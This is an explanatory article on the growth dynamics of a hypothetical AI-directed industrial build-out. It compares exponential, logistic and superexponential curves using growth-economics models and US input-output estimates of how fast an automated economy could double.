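# Exponential or logistic growth in AI-directed industrial expansion, and how to tell them apart before the inflection

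## What the two curves are and what is supposed to grow

An AI-directed build-out is an expansion of factories, machines and energy supply that AI systems plan and robots largely carry out, with the output used for further expansion. No such build-out exists yet. The idea draws attention because human labour has always limited industrial growth. A steel company can order more furnaces, but it can't manufacture the workers to run them. If machines could do the work of steelworkers, miners and electricians, industry could produce every input it needs, including its own workforce, and its growth could compound. People disagree about how long and how fast it would compound. Growth might hold at a constant percentage per year, speed up as the machines improve, or slow down as the system runs out of room to expand.

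### Machines that make machines

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a set of factories in which machines make parts for other machines. Only the set as a whole can reproduce, not any single robot. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace the inputs each product needs. Steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity, machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics, and a new factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. Most of the robots would look nothing like people. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) lists robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on moving bases.

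Growth starts to compound once the supply chain forms a loop, in which mines supply steelworks, steelworks supply machine builders, and machine builders equip new mines. Today most output leaves this loop. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, by Binder's figures, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. In an AI-directed build-out, a far larger share would go back into the loop, because extra factories would no longer stand idle for lack of workers.

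### Robots, capital or power

Growth can be measured by the number of robots, by the capital stock (all the buildings, machines and infrastructure, valued at some set of prices), or by the power the system captures, in watts. These measures give different answers. Money totals such as GDP are a poor choice. Binder leaves GDP aside because machines that make more machines would drive down the prices used to calculate it. The capital stock has the same problem to a lesser degree.

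*The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) simulates the first years of a build-out with today's production methods and finds that different parts of the economy double at different times. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the present economy makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the last to double. In the scenario that includes the cost of robots and computing and runs equipment at today's hours, utilities output first doubles after 4.3 years, doubles again 1.9 years later, and doubles a third time 1.5 years after that. The number of robots starts near zero. With equipment running around the clock, the number passes 20 million in about the fourth year and settles into doubling roughly once a year.

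As that simulated economy changes its composition, the electricity figures show accelerating growth, while the growth rate of the robot count falls from a very high start. An observer tracking electricity might credit better technology, although the model holds technology fixed, and one counting robots might suspect a ceiling, although the model contains none that could explain the slowdown.

The first illusion comes from adding a growing system to a constant one. If an old power system stays at 100 units while an automated one starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, their total grows by 1% in the first year and 39% in the seventh. Its growth rate approaches 100% a year only once the old system is negligible.

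Ecologists have met this problem in animal populations. Deveau, Karsten and Teismann (2018), in *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory*, worked with counts of mites on apple trees early in the season, when food was plentiful and growth should have been exponential. Instead, the total rose and fell as waves of eggs, juveniles and adults succeeded one another. In the standard theory of such populations, the only total that grows exactly exponentially from the first day weights each individual by its expected contribution to later generations. The industrial equivalent would weight a machine tool or a half-built power station by what it adds to future production, but nobody publishes that figure. Once growth is balanced, with every sector expanding at the same rate, the weights no longer matter and any physical count can be used instead.

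Until then, power use is probably the most useful single measure. Everything in the chain needs energy, power use can be added up across mines and chip plants without using prices, and several of the physical limits on expansion are limits on energy. But power use will understate growth if the system comes to produce more per watt.

### The two equations

Let N be the size of the system in the chosen unit and t the time in years. The expression dN/dt then stands for the amount by which N increases per year. Exponential growth follows the equation

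dN/dt = rN

where r is a constant. Dividing the yearly increase by the present size gives the growth rate, g, and here g equals r at every size. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a growth rate of 0.69 per year means doubling every year. The equation fits a build-out in which each unit of capital yields the same amount of new capital per year however many other units there are.

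Logistic growth adds one factor:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, the size at which growth stops; ecologists call it the carrying capacity. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still free. When N is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential, with r as its starting growth rate. As N rises, the growth rate g = r(1 − N/K) falls linearly with N and reaches zero at K. The absolute yearly increase keeps rising at first, because the falling percentage applies to a growing base, and peaks when N is half of K. This is the inflection point, after which each year adds less than the year before.

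The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the second equation in 1838. Malthus had held that an unhindered population multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and Verhulst wanted a formula for the hindrance. He wrote the growth of a population p as mp − φ(p), where m is the unhindered growth rate and φ is a retarding function (Delmas, 2004, *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*). He tried four functions for φ: np², np³, np⁴ and n log p, with n a constant fitted to the data. All four gave similar results, so he kept np² as the simplest hypothesis. Writing r for m and K for m/n turns his formula into the one above. Verhulst wrote that only the future could reveal how the retarding force really worked, and he did not claim to have found the true law.

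His caution was justified. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) reports that he put the ceiling of the Belgian population at 6.6 million in 1845, and that two years later a different retarding function raised it by almost half, to 9.5 million.

Despite its name, the logistic equation contains nothing about transport. Verhulst introduced the word "logistic" in 1845 without explanation, in a diagram that set his *courbe logistique* beside the exponential, which he called the *courbe logarithmique*. MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst* quotes one modern author's guess that he had army supply in mind, but a likelier source is the old Greek term for the art of calculation. Longer hauls may well slow the growth of a large industrial system, but whether that growth follows a logistic curve depends on how hauling costs rise with the system's size.

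### An example with a one-year doubling time

Set r at 0.69 per year, in line with Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, and start at 1% of the ceiling. The growth rate is then 1% below r, at 0.686, a difference no industrial statistics would pick up. Solving the logistic equation for the moment when N reaches K/2 gives

time to inflection = ln(K/N₀ − 1) / r

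where N₀ is the present size and ln the natural logarithm. With K/N₀ at 100 the answer is 6.6 years.

For much of that time the growth rate seems to change little. If the starting size is 1 and the ceiling is 100, an exponential system reaches 8 after three years and a logistic one reaches 7.5. After five years they are at 32 and 24, at the inflection 99 and 50, and after ten years 1,024 and 91. The logistic system takes about three and a half of the 6.6 years before its inflection to climb from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, where its growth rate is still nine-tenths of r. The inflection is then 3.2 years away.

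If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting size instead of 100, the inflection comes after 10.0 years, about 3.3 years later than before. A tenfold error in the ceiling always shifts the inflection by about 3.3 doubling times, provided the system starts far below the ceiling, because ten is roughly 2 to the power of 3.3. A hundredfold error shifts it by 6.6. The doubling time affects the date much more. If the system doubled every two years, the inflection would come after 13.3 years even with the original ceiling, the same shift as a hundredfold error in it would cause.

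A rough estimate of the ceiling, K, is enough to predict when growth will reach its inflection point, so for that purpose it is more useful to estimate the growth rate carefully. Predicting the system's final size does require an accurate K, because a tenfold error in K is a tenfold error in the final size.

### Other ways to bend

Nothing obliges an industrial system to slow down in a straight line. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on forecasting with S-shaped curves, write the general case as

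dN/dt = rH(N)N

The damping function H multiplies the growth rate and falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling as size rises. The inflection comes where H(N)N is largest. The logistic curve is the case H = 1 − N/K. The table compares it with three other damping functions, all for r = 0.69 per year and a start at 1% of the ceiling.

| Damping function H | Fall in growth rate at 1% of ceiling | Fall at 10% of ceiling | Size at inflection | Years to inflection |
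|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − √(N/K) | 10% | 32% | 44% of K | 8.3 |
| 1 − N/K (logistic) | 1% | 10% | 50% of K | 6.6 |
| 1 − (N/K)² | 0.01% | 1% | 58% of K | 6.1 |
| 1 up to K/2, then 2 − 2N/K | none | none | 50% of K | 5.6 |

The square in the third row corresponds to Verhulst's second candidate, np³. The last row is an example from Sandberg and colleagues, in which growth is purely exponential up to the inflection. Verhulst moved in that direction in the 1845 paper, where he made the early part of his curve exponential and started the logistic part only after a definite time (Garrison, Morton and Norman, *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*).

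Across these four cases, the date of the inflection varies by less than three years, but the amount of warning varies greatly. A drag on growth that rises with the square root of size reduces the growth rate by a tenth when the system is still at 1% of its ceiling, early enough for an attentive observer to notice. A limit that has no effect until the system reaches half its ceiling can't be detected in the growth figures before then. Which case a real build-out resembles depends on the physical constraints involved, and there is no special reason to assume the logistic curve is the right one.

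The choice of curve affects even the estimated starting growth rate. When Deveau and colleagues fitted the first 30 days of their mite counts, a simple exponential gave a growth rate of 0.12 and a simple logistic curve gave 0.46.

Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that its rate rises as the system expands, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that can replicate themselves, which raise the growth rate, from machines that can also improve themselves, which make it accelerate. Forethought applies the same reasoning to robots. With constant technology and no shortage of resources, robots multiply at a constant rate; if they become twice as easy to make, the rate doubles. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought guesses that the robot population would double between one and five times before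 its growth rate doubled.

Forethought lists a figure of three for the economy as a whole, meaning that the growth rate doubles with every three doublings in size. If the growth rate rises smoothly with the number of robots at that pace, starting from a one-year doubling time, the formula reaches infinity after 4.3 years. No physical system does that, so superexponential growth can only describe a phase. That phase can still lead to a ceiling. Better technology can raise the growth rate while the system is small, and crowding or scarcity can lower it later, so acceleration in the early years is no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

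What to expect from a real build-out depends on two questions. The first is which costs of reproducing mines, factories and power plants rise with size, how steeply they rise, and which curve that implies. The second is what someone could measure besides output to identify the curve in time, since output figures may look exponential until the inflection is only a few doublings away.

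## What economic growth models predict once machines replace labour

As long as machines need workers, an economy that adds only machines gets less from each additional one. Since the Industrial Revolution, rich countries have therefore relied on technology that makes each worker about 2% more productive every year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys what standard growth models predict once machines can do the workers' jobs. Growth speeds up in most of them. Whether it then holds steady, keeps accelerating or falls back depends on each model's assumptions about research and about inputs that reinvestment can't multiply.

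### Capital that makes capital

In the simplest model, output needs nothing but capital. Let N be the amount of capital and A the amount of new capital that one unit can produce in a year, so that yearly output is Y = AN. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

dN/dt = sAN − dN

Dividing by N gives a growth rate of g = sA − d, which doesn't depend on N, so growth is exponential. With illustrative values of A = 0.5, s = 0.4 and d = 0.05, g is 0.15 and capital doubles every 4.6 years. If the economy reinvested everything, g would be 0.45 and capital would double every 1.5 years.

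The model assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling capital doubles output. Economists usually defend this by replication, arguing that a second factory identical to the first should produce as much. The argument holds as long as the two factories don't compete for the same ore, land or power line.

For machines to keep multiplying at full speed, only the industries that make capital goods have to run without human labour. Trammell and Korinek point out that consumption may grow slowly in the meantime if restaurants and hospitals still need staff. A build-out could therefore be well under way before it had much visible effect on household spending.

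Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap artificial workers would have to be for world output to grow by more than 30% a year, which they call "explosive" growth. They hold technology fixed and put the cost of the computing needed to match one human worker at about $15,000, so an economy that saved 20% of its output would pass the threshold. That cost excludes a robot body, and they mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. Adding one such robot per worker to their formula raises the required saving rate to about 83%. Mass production would probably make robots much cheaper, and a robot can work more than one shift, but for physical work the result depends heavily on the cost of robots.

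The best-known early estimate, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), has a similar weakness. It models an economy in which general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. While people do the work, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do every job, output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on human staff for some jobs, and those jobs keep a weight of 5% in production, output doubles every 27 months. Growth is exponential in all three cases because Hanson chose assumptions that allow steady growth. The acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. With that price held constant, Hanson's formula gives growth of 4.3% a year even under full automation. The main inputs to a build-out made largely of steel, concrete and motors can't be expected to halve in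 price every two years, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to how fast the build-out would grow.

### Machines that also do the research

If A rises over time, the growth rate rises with it. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, robots double their number in one year and triple it in the next. A rises through research, and once machines do the research, more capital also means more research. Against this, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A common way to write both effects is

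growth rate of A = cRᵠ¹ / Aᵠ²

where R is research effort and c a constant. The exponent φ₁ (written ᵠ¹ above) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ₂ how quickly ideas get harder.

Erdil and Besiroglu combine this with a production equation in which capital may have diminishing returns, Y = AN^α. With α = 1 returns are constant, and a lower α means that extra capital yields less. Growth is superexponential if

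α + φ₁/φ₂ > 1

If capital and research effort both increase tenfold, the growth rate rises when output increases more than tenfold, because there is then more output to reinvest per unit of capital. In the long run, ten times the research effort multiplies A by 10 to the power φ₁/φ₂. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 for this ratio from a study of American productivity by Bloom and colleagues, so A roughly doubles. The extra capital must then raise output more than 4.8-fold on its own, which requires an α above 0.68. With constant returns, α is 1, and any useful amount of automated research is enough to raise the growth rate.

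The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply and that the low threshold rests on "a few mammoth assumptions". The figure of 0.32 already allows for new ideas getting harder to find, so the more serious doubt concerns α. α stays near 1 only while all the important physical inputs can expand together. If some run short as the system grows, α falls, and an economy that accelerated while it was small can slow later.

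Research progress might also become explosive while humans still do the production work. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study this case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where A is the efficiency of AI software. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the amount of AI research labour equals computing power times A, so better software directly increases the effort going into software research. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates if the ratio of φ₁ to φ₂ is above 1. The economy-wide ratio is 0.32, but Trammell and Korinek cite estimates above 1 for software and around 5 for semiconductors. The case for an explosion in software is therefore stronger than the case for one in technology as a whole. A software explosion would improve the designs and robot control available for industrial expansion,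 but factories would still take time to build. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information that only real production generates, in which case the physical economy would slow software progress too.

### Acceleration up to a ceiling

The standard equation for accelerating growth is dN/dt = kN^p. When p is 1 growth is exponential, and when p is above 1 it is hyperbolic, which means that N reaches infinity at a finite date. No real system gets that far, but Ord argues that a hyperbola can still describe most of the rise and fail only near a plateau. Setting p to 2 and adding the logistic bracket gives an example:

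dN/dt = kN²(1 − N/K)

Here the growth rate rises until the system reaches half its ceiling, which is where a logistic system has its inflection. This system's inflection comes at two-thirds of the ceiling, less than half a doubling later. Someone tracking the growth rate would therefore see it only rise until shortly before the inflection.

But if this system started at 1% of its ceiling with a doubling time of one year, it would be doubling every two weeks by the time it reached half its ceiling, which is faster than anyone can build steelworks. Ord's main argument is about this kind of delay, the generation time between one set of machines and the set those machines build. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. If each round also adds a fixed percentage, growth settles into an exponential.

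For AI research, Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while the feedback loop gets shorter, continue as a fast exponential once the loop can't shrink further, and then level off. Industry probably has a longer minimum loop time than software, since concrete has to cure and ships have to cross oceans. Unless construction times keep falling, the accelerating phase of a build-out should be fairly short.

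### An essential task that machines cannot do

Suppose now that machines can do nearly everything. Take ten equally important tasks, each with one unit of human labour, and let output be the harmonic mean of the ten inputs:

Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and its output is 10 divided by the sum of 1/input across those tasks. With every input at 1, output is 1. Machines then take over nine tasks and supply practically unlimited amounts of each, so nine of the fractions shrink to nothing and output rises to 10. The displaced workers move to the tenth task, which now has ten units of labour, and output reaches 100. It can't go higher while the tenth task depends on the same number of people.

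Erdil and Besiroglu get the same hundredfold gain from a general formula. If people must still do a quarter of the tasks, and tasks replace one another less easily, the gain is only eightfold. They base how easily tasks replace one another on estimates for capital and labour across the whole US economy, which may be too high for industrial processes with fixed recipes. If tasks can't replace one another at all, leaving a tenth of them to people still permits a tenfold gain, because workers from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. Retrained workers can't relieve a mineral shortage, so if the scarce input is a mineral with no substitute, output doesn't rise at all.

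Growth towards such a limit does not follow a logistic curve. Let the machine input m in each of the nine tasks start at 1 and grow by reinvestment. Output is then

Y = 100m / (m + 90)

and its ceiling, K, is 100. As output approaches K, two things happen. Each machine yields less output to reinvest, so the machines multiply more slowly, and each extra machine adds less to output. Both effects are proportional to 1 − Y/K. Leaving wear aside, the growth rate of output is therefore

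g = r(1 − Y/K)²

The equation for a logistic curve has the same bracketed term, but not squared. The table compares the two for r = 0.69 per year, starting at 1% of the ceiling.

| | Logistic curve | Bottleneck curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in growth rate at 10% of ceiling | 10% | 19% |
| Output at inflection | 50% of K | 33% of K |
| Years to inflection | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Years from inflection to 90% of ceiling | 3.2 | 16.5 |

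The inflection comes at almost the same time, but the bottleneck curve then takes five times as long to approach its ceiling. In this example, the number of machines has no inflection. Its yearly increase rises towards a constant, so machines keep accumulating long after output has levelled off.

A fixed resource also slows growth, by an amount that depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Trammell and Korinek consider a fixed resource, such as land, that other inputs can partly replace and that earns 5% of income. If technology is fixed and depreciation is ignored, a tenfold expansion lowers the growth rate by only 11%, and a thousandfold expansion by 29%. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth settles at 20% a year instead of falling to zero. If nothing can replace the resource, growth eventually falls to the rate at which technology raises the output from each unit of it.

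In their 2023 debate *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which inventing new technology requires many separate tasks. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while the work on every task becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2% a year indefinitely. If machines eventually take over the last task, human labour is no longer a bottleneck and growth surges. A falling growth rate can therefore come before a plateau, a slower exponential or a new acceleration, and an observer can't tell which to expect from the decline alone.

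### How likely the economists think it is

After judging nine objections separately, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all human work.

| Objection | How it would keep growth down | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Inputs that cannot expand | Land, energy or slow-to-build capital runs short | Unlikely |
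| Slow automation | The gains arrive over many decades | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI | Owners keep people in charge of key decisions | Unlikely |
| Flawed statistics | Official figures miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Harder research | New ideas yield less than past estimates imply | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human work | Customers refuse machine-made services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies | AI raises growth no more than electricity did | Very unlikely |
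| Laws of physics | Fundamental limits cap production | Very unlikely |

Several of the objections matter only if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. For a build-out measured in watts or tonnes, flawed statistics hardly matter, and the shortage of inputs matters most. Erdil and Besiroglu first gave that objection a 40% probability, based on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in economic history, then lowered it because present returns to labour and capital look well above their threshold.

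Clancy and Besiroglu disagree in their debate about what past automation implies. Clancy gives a 10% to 20% probability to growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, lasting a decade or more, while Besiroglu gives it 65%. Clancy argues that machines have been taking over work for more than a century without raising American growth above 2%, and expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI as well. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines automated small segments of production at a time, while AI could take on many tasks at once. Clancy's doubts about cognitive work have come to look weaker since 2023, but the doubts about raw materials, building permits and the time that physical tests take still apply, and those are the ones relevant to factories and mines. According to Trammell and Korinek, the economic tests that William Nordhaus devised for such an acceleration showed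 no sign of one up to 2025.

### Who would want so much output

All these models assume that someone buys what the machines make. In a discussion of Hanson's ideas on Econlib (2010), a reader asked whether a small group of owners who already had most of what they wanted would buy enough to keep the economy going.

Part of the answer is that investment is also demand. An order for a new steelworks uses up output just as an order for cars does, and in a build-out most orders would come from other parts of the loop. But private investors build factories because they expect someone to want the products eventually. Trammell and Korinek examine whether owners might stop saving as they get richer. The more new capital each machine produces, the higher the interest rate and the greater the reward for postponing consumption. They find that when machine productivity keeps rising, saving can't fall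 fast enough to stop the acceleration unless owners become less and less willing to wait for extra consumption as they grow richer. The objection is therefore coherent, but it requires people's desire for more consumption to fade quickly.

The objection that limited demand would hold back growth applies mainly to consumer goods. Clancy notes that when an industry's output grows much faster than demand, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not, and that AI systems might one day own property and buy things themselves.

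Rivalry between states could create demand with no obvious limit, since each side wants more than the other has. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the incentive to adopt AI with the incentive to acquire nuclear weapons. They also cite England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which began in the 1780s and was abandoned in the 1840s after decades of smuggling. They argue from these cases that some AI adoption would escape regulation, but the same rivalry would also make governments willing customers. Military demand would slow growth, however, because weapons don't add to productive capacity. A state that spends its output on them lowers the reinvested share s, and therefore the growth rate.

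If a few owners or governments place most of the orders, the growth curve also depends on their decisions. They could stop the expansion at any size, by treaty or because they have as much output as they want, without the growth rate falling first.

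## What production accounts say about the speed of self-reproduction

In the simplest growth models, the growth rate depends on how much new capital a unit of capital can make in a year, and economists usually choose a value for illustration. Binder calculates one for the United States from government statistics in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He finds that American industry, run by machines but otherwise using the methods of 2017, could double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested all its output. If people consumed a good part of the output, doubling would take 15 to 26 months.

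### From purchase records to a growth rate

An input-output table has a row for each product and a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the ore, electricity and machining that smelters bought in a year. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950. By Binder's account, the forecast was within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys American firms every five years, and the latest full tables describe 2017. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

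These tables provide three sets of coefficients. A is the amount of each product used to make one unit of another, such as the steel in a car. (In the growth models above, A stood for productivity.) B is the stock of each capital good that an industry must own per unit of yearly output, such as the presses in a car plant. D is the amount of each capital good that the industry needs each year, per unit of output, to replace worn-out ones.

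Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes or exports anything, whatever remains after inputs and replacements becomes new capital. For all industries to grow at the same rate g, that remainder has to equal g times the capital they already use:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Equations of this form have solutions only for certain values of g, called eigenvalues. The Von Neumann growth rate is the eigenvalue whose x has a positive output for every industry. It is the fastest balanced rate that these methods allow, and its x is the mix of industries that can sustain it.

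A small example shows where the number comes from. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine contains two tonnes of steel. It takes half a machine to produce a tonne of steel a year and one machine to produce a machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out annually. To build 100 machines a year, the economy needs 200 tonnes of steel, which keeps 100 machines busy, and another 100 machines to do the building. So 200 machines make 100 new ones. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 enlarge the fleet, which gives a growth rate of 80/200, or 0.4 per year, and a doubling time of 1.7 years. With s for steel output and m for machine output, the matrix equation becomes

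s − 2m = 0

m − 0.1(0.5s + m) = g(0.5s + m)

Putting s = 2m into the second line gives 0.8m = 2gm, so g is again 0.4.

If the machines ran twice as many hours, the same 200 would make 200 new ones a year. With wear still at 20, g would rise to 0.9. Growth more than doubles because the calculation assumes that machines age with time rather than use. Prices do not affect g, even though real tables are in dollars. If the price of steel doubled, each machine would contain twice as many dollars of steel, but each dollar of steel would need half as much machinery, so the two changes would cancel.

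The size of the economy has no effect on g either. A fleet of two hundred million machines would grow at 0.4 per year, the same rate as a fleet of two hundred. Long-run growth in such a model is exponential by assumption, because the coefficients stay the same at every size. If deeper mines doubled the machinery needed per tonne of steel, 100 new machines a year would require a fleet of 300, and g would fall to 0.23. The shape of the growth curve depends on how coefficients like this one change as the economy expands, and a table for a single year gives only the speed in that year.

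### What the American tables give

*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from 398 sectors and adds two, robots and computing, to replace the workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it hardly ever stops. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and controls or replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

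The table below gives annual growth rates under three assumptions about running hours. Each row adds a cost to the row above. "Emergency" means plants' own estimates of what they could produce in a national emergency, running around the clock except for maintenance.

| | Today's hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at their expected cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
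| Twice as much capital in mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Running hours matter far more than the price of robots. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in the fast-growing economy, so even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the emergency rate in the second row would fall only to 0.46. Most of the effort goes into heavy industry, with construction rising from 5% of output to 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and basic metals from under 1% to 7%.

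Rates in other rich countries are similar, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France when labour is treated as free and the data are coarser. This range excludes Ireland and Britain. Ireland's rate is inflated because multinational companies book profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes output look large relative to the capital in the country, and the British capital statistics appear to be faulty. The rate for the United States is 0.54 with the coarser data and 0.61 with the detailed tables, so combining industries seems to lower the estimate slightly.

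The American calculation covers 398 sectors, but statistics on capital exist for only about 70 groups of industries, so it uses the group average for every sector in a group. For example, it assigns makers of machine tools and makers of air conditioners the same capital per dollar of output. The growth rate depends mainly on that ratio, so errors in the figures for a few heavy industries could noticeably raise or lower it.

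The last row of the table depends on people's preferences rather than on engineering. It comes from a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The published results fit the formula

g = (G − 0.10) / 1.5

where G is the growth rate with full reinvestment. The 0.10 is the yearly discount on the future, and the 1.5 measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These values imply that the economy reinvests between 54% and 60% of its output in the two faster columns. Competition could push the share higher. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing twice as much as the second within two years.

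### What waiting costs

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. Let a be the growth rate if new capital went to work at once, and T the delay before it does. The capital added today then comes from output that was ready T years ago, when the system was smaller:

dN/dt = a × N(t − T)

In a system that grows steadily at rate g, the size T years ago was today's size times exp(−gT). Dividing both sides by N gives

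g = a × exp(−gT)

The unknown g appears on both sides because the faster the system grows, the more a given delay holds it back. For a = 0.69 and a delay of two years, the solution is g = 0.35. At that rate the system doubles during the delay, so only half of today's capacity contributed to the capital now coming into service. The next table compares these machines with a design that is four times as productive.

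| Delay | Growth rate, ordinary machines | Doubling time | Growth rate, machines four times as productive | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 12 months | 2.77 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 0.60 | 14 months | 1.78 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 16 months | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 0.44 | 19 months | 1.01 | 8 months |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 24 months | 0.69 | 12 months |

With a two-year construction delay, machines that are four times as productive only double the system's growth rate. A longer delay reduces the gain from better machines and increases the gain from faster construction.

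This one-line equation closely reproduces the results of the detailed 400-sector model. With a half-year delay on all capital, it lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59, compared with 0.58 in the detailed model. For the main results, Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, the average piece waits about half the building time, so a six-month wait corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. If buildings had an average wait of two years, the rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.49 even with no delay on equipment.

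A delay penalty lowers the growth rate by the same amount at every size, so it doesn't make growth depart from an exponential. It would do so only if the delays lengthened as the system expanded, for instance because materials had to travel further.

The row with doubled capital in mining and fossil fuels is supposed to cover a switch to cleaner power, but separate calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* give a much larger reduction in growth. At costs projected for 2030, a fully electric economy grows at 0.45 per year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and at 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night. These rates exclude delays. The difference between 0.70 and 0.59 in the earlier table implies an average delay of about three and a half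 months, which would lower the electric rates to roughly 0.40 and 0.44, or doubling every 19 to 21 months. Annual doubling with present methods therefore depends on burning fossil fuels, although the fourth part of the series argues that much lighter solar equipment could remove this disadvantage.

### Why early growth speeds up

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of the series starts from the actual American mix and calculates the fastest route to the right one that keeps household consumption at or above today's level. In the fastest case, with emergency running hours and no delays, the output of utilities doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and reaches eight times its starting level after 4.9.

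The three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The average growth rate therefore rises from 0.29 to 0.50 and then to 0.63 per year, approaching the 0.71 that this version of the model can sustain. Since the model holds technology fixed, the speed-up comes entirely from the shift towards construction, metals and machinery, and it stops once that shift is complete.

The same speed-up would occur in an economy five doublings from its ceiling, and it could even hide the ceiling's approach. Suppose rising costs had reduced the growth rate by a fifth by the third doubling. Utilities would then be growing at about 0.50 instead of 0.63, and an observer would see growth that had accelerated and then held steady.

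More realistic assumptions lengthen the transition. An average delay of four to six months postpones the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the economy also consumes half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no further gain in the early years, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Dismantling existing shops and offices for their parts saves a few months at most.

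Because a separate automated sector grows by compounding, the amount invested in it has surprisingly little effect on how soon total output doubles. If investors put in 13% of GDP each year, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

These calculations assume a planner who always picks the fastest path, which real owners might not do. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. That is fair, because the figures describe what the production methods allow after full automation, not whether full automation will arrive or whether people will want the factories.

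### Methods chosen for fast copying

American factories are designed for expensive workers and interest rates of around 5%. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital would be especially valuable because it could be used to make more capital. The third part of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it adapted its methods to these conditions without inventing anything new. It sets separate delays for each industry, based on the fastest times that firms have demonstrated, allows no time for permits, and starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year.

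The safest saving comes from removing what exists only for human staff, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll services. This alone raises the rate to 0.88. Three further changes are less certain:

- Average plants could copy the management of the best ones.
- Robots could do more of the work with simpler equipment, since their labour would cost only about 8% of a present-day wage.
- Builders could make capital lighter and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine with a 30-year life would see output grow a billionfold, so nearly all its working life would fall in years when it hardly counted.

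All four changes together bring the rate to 1.28.

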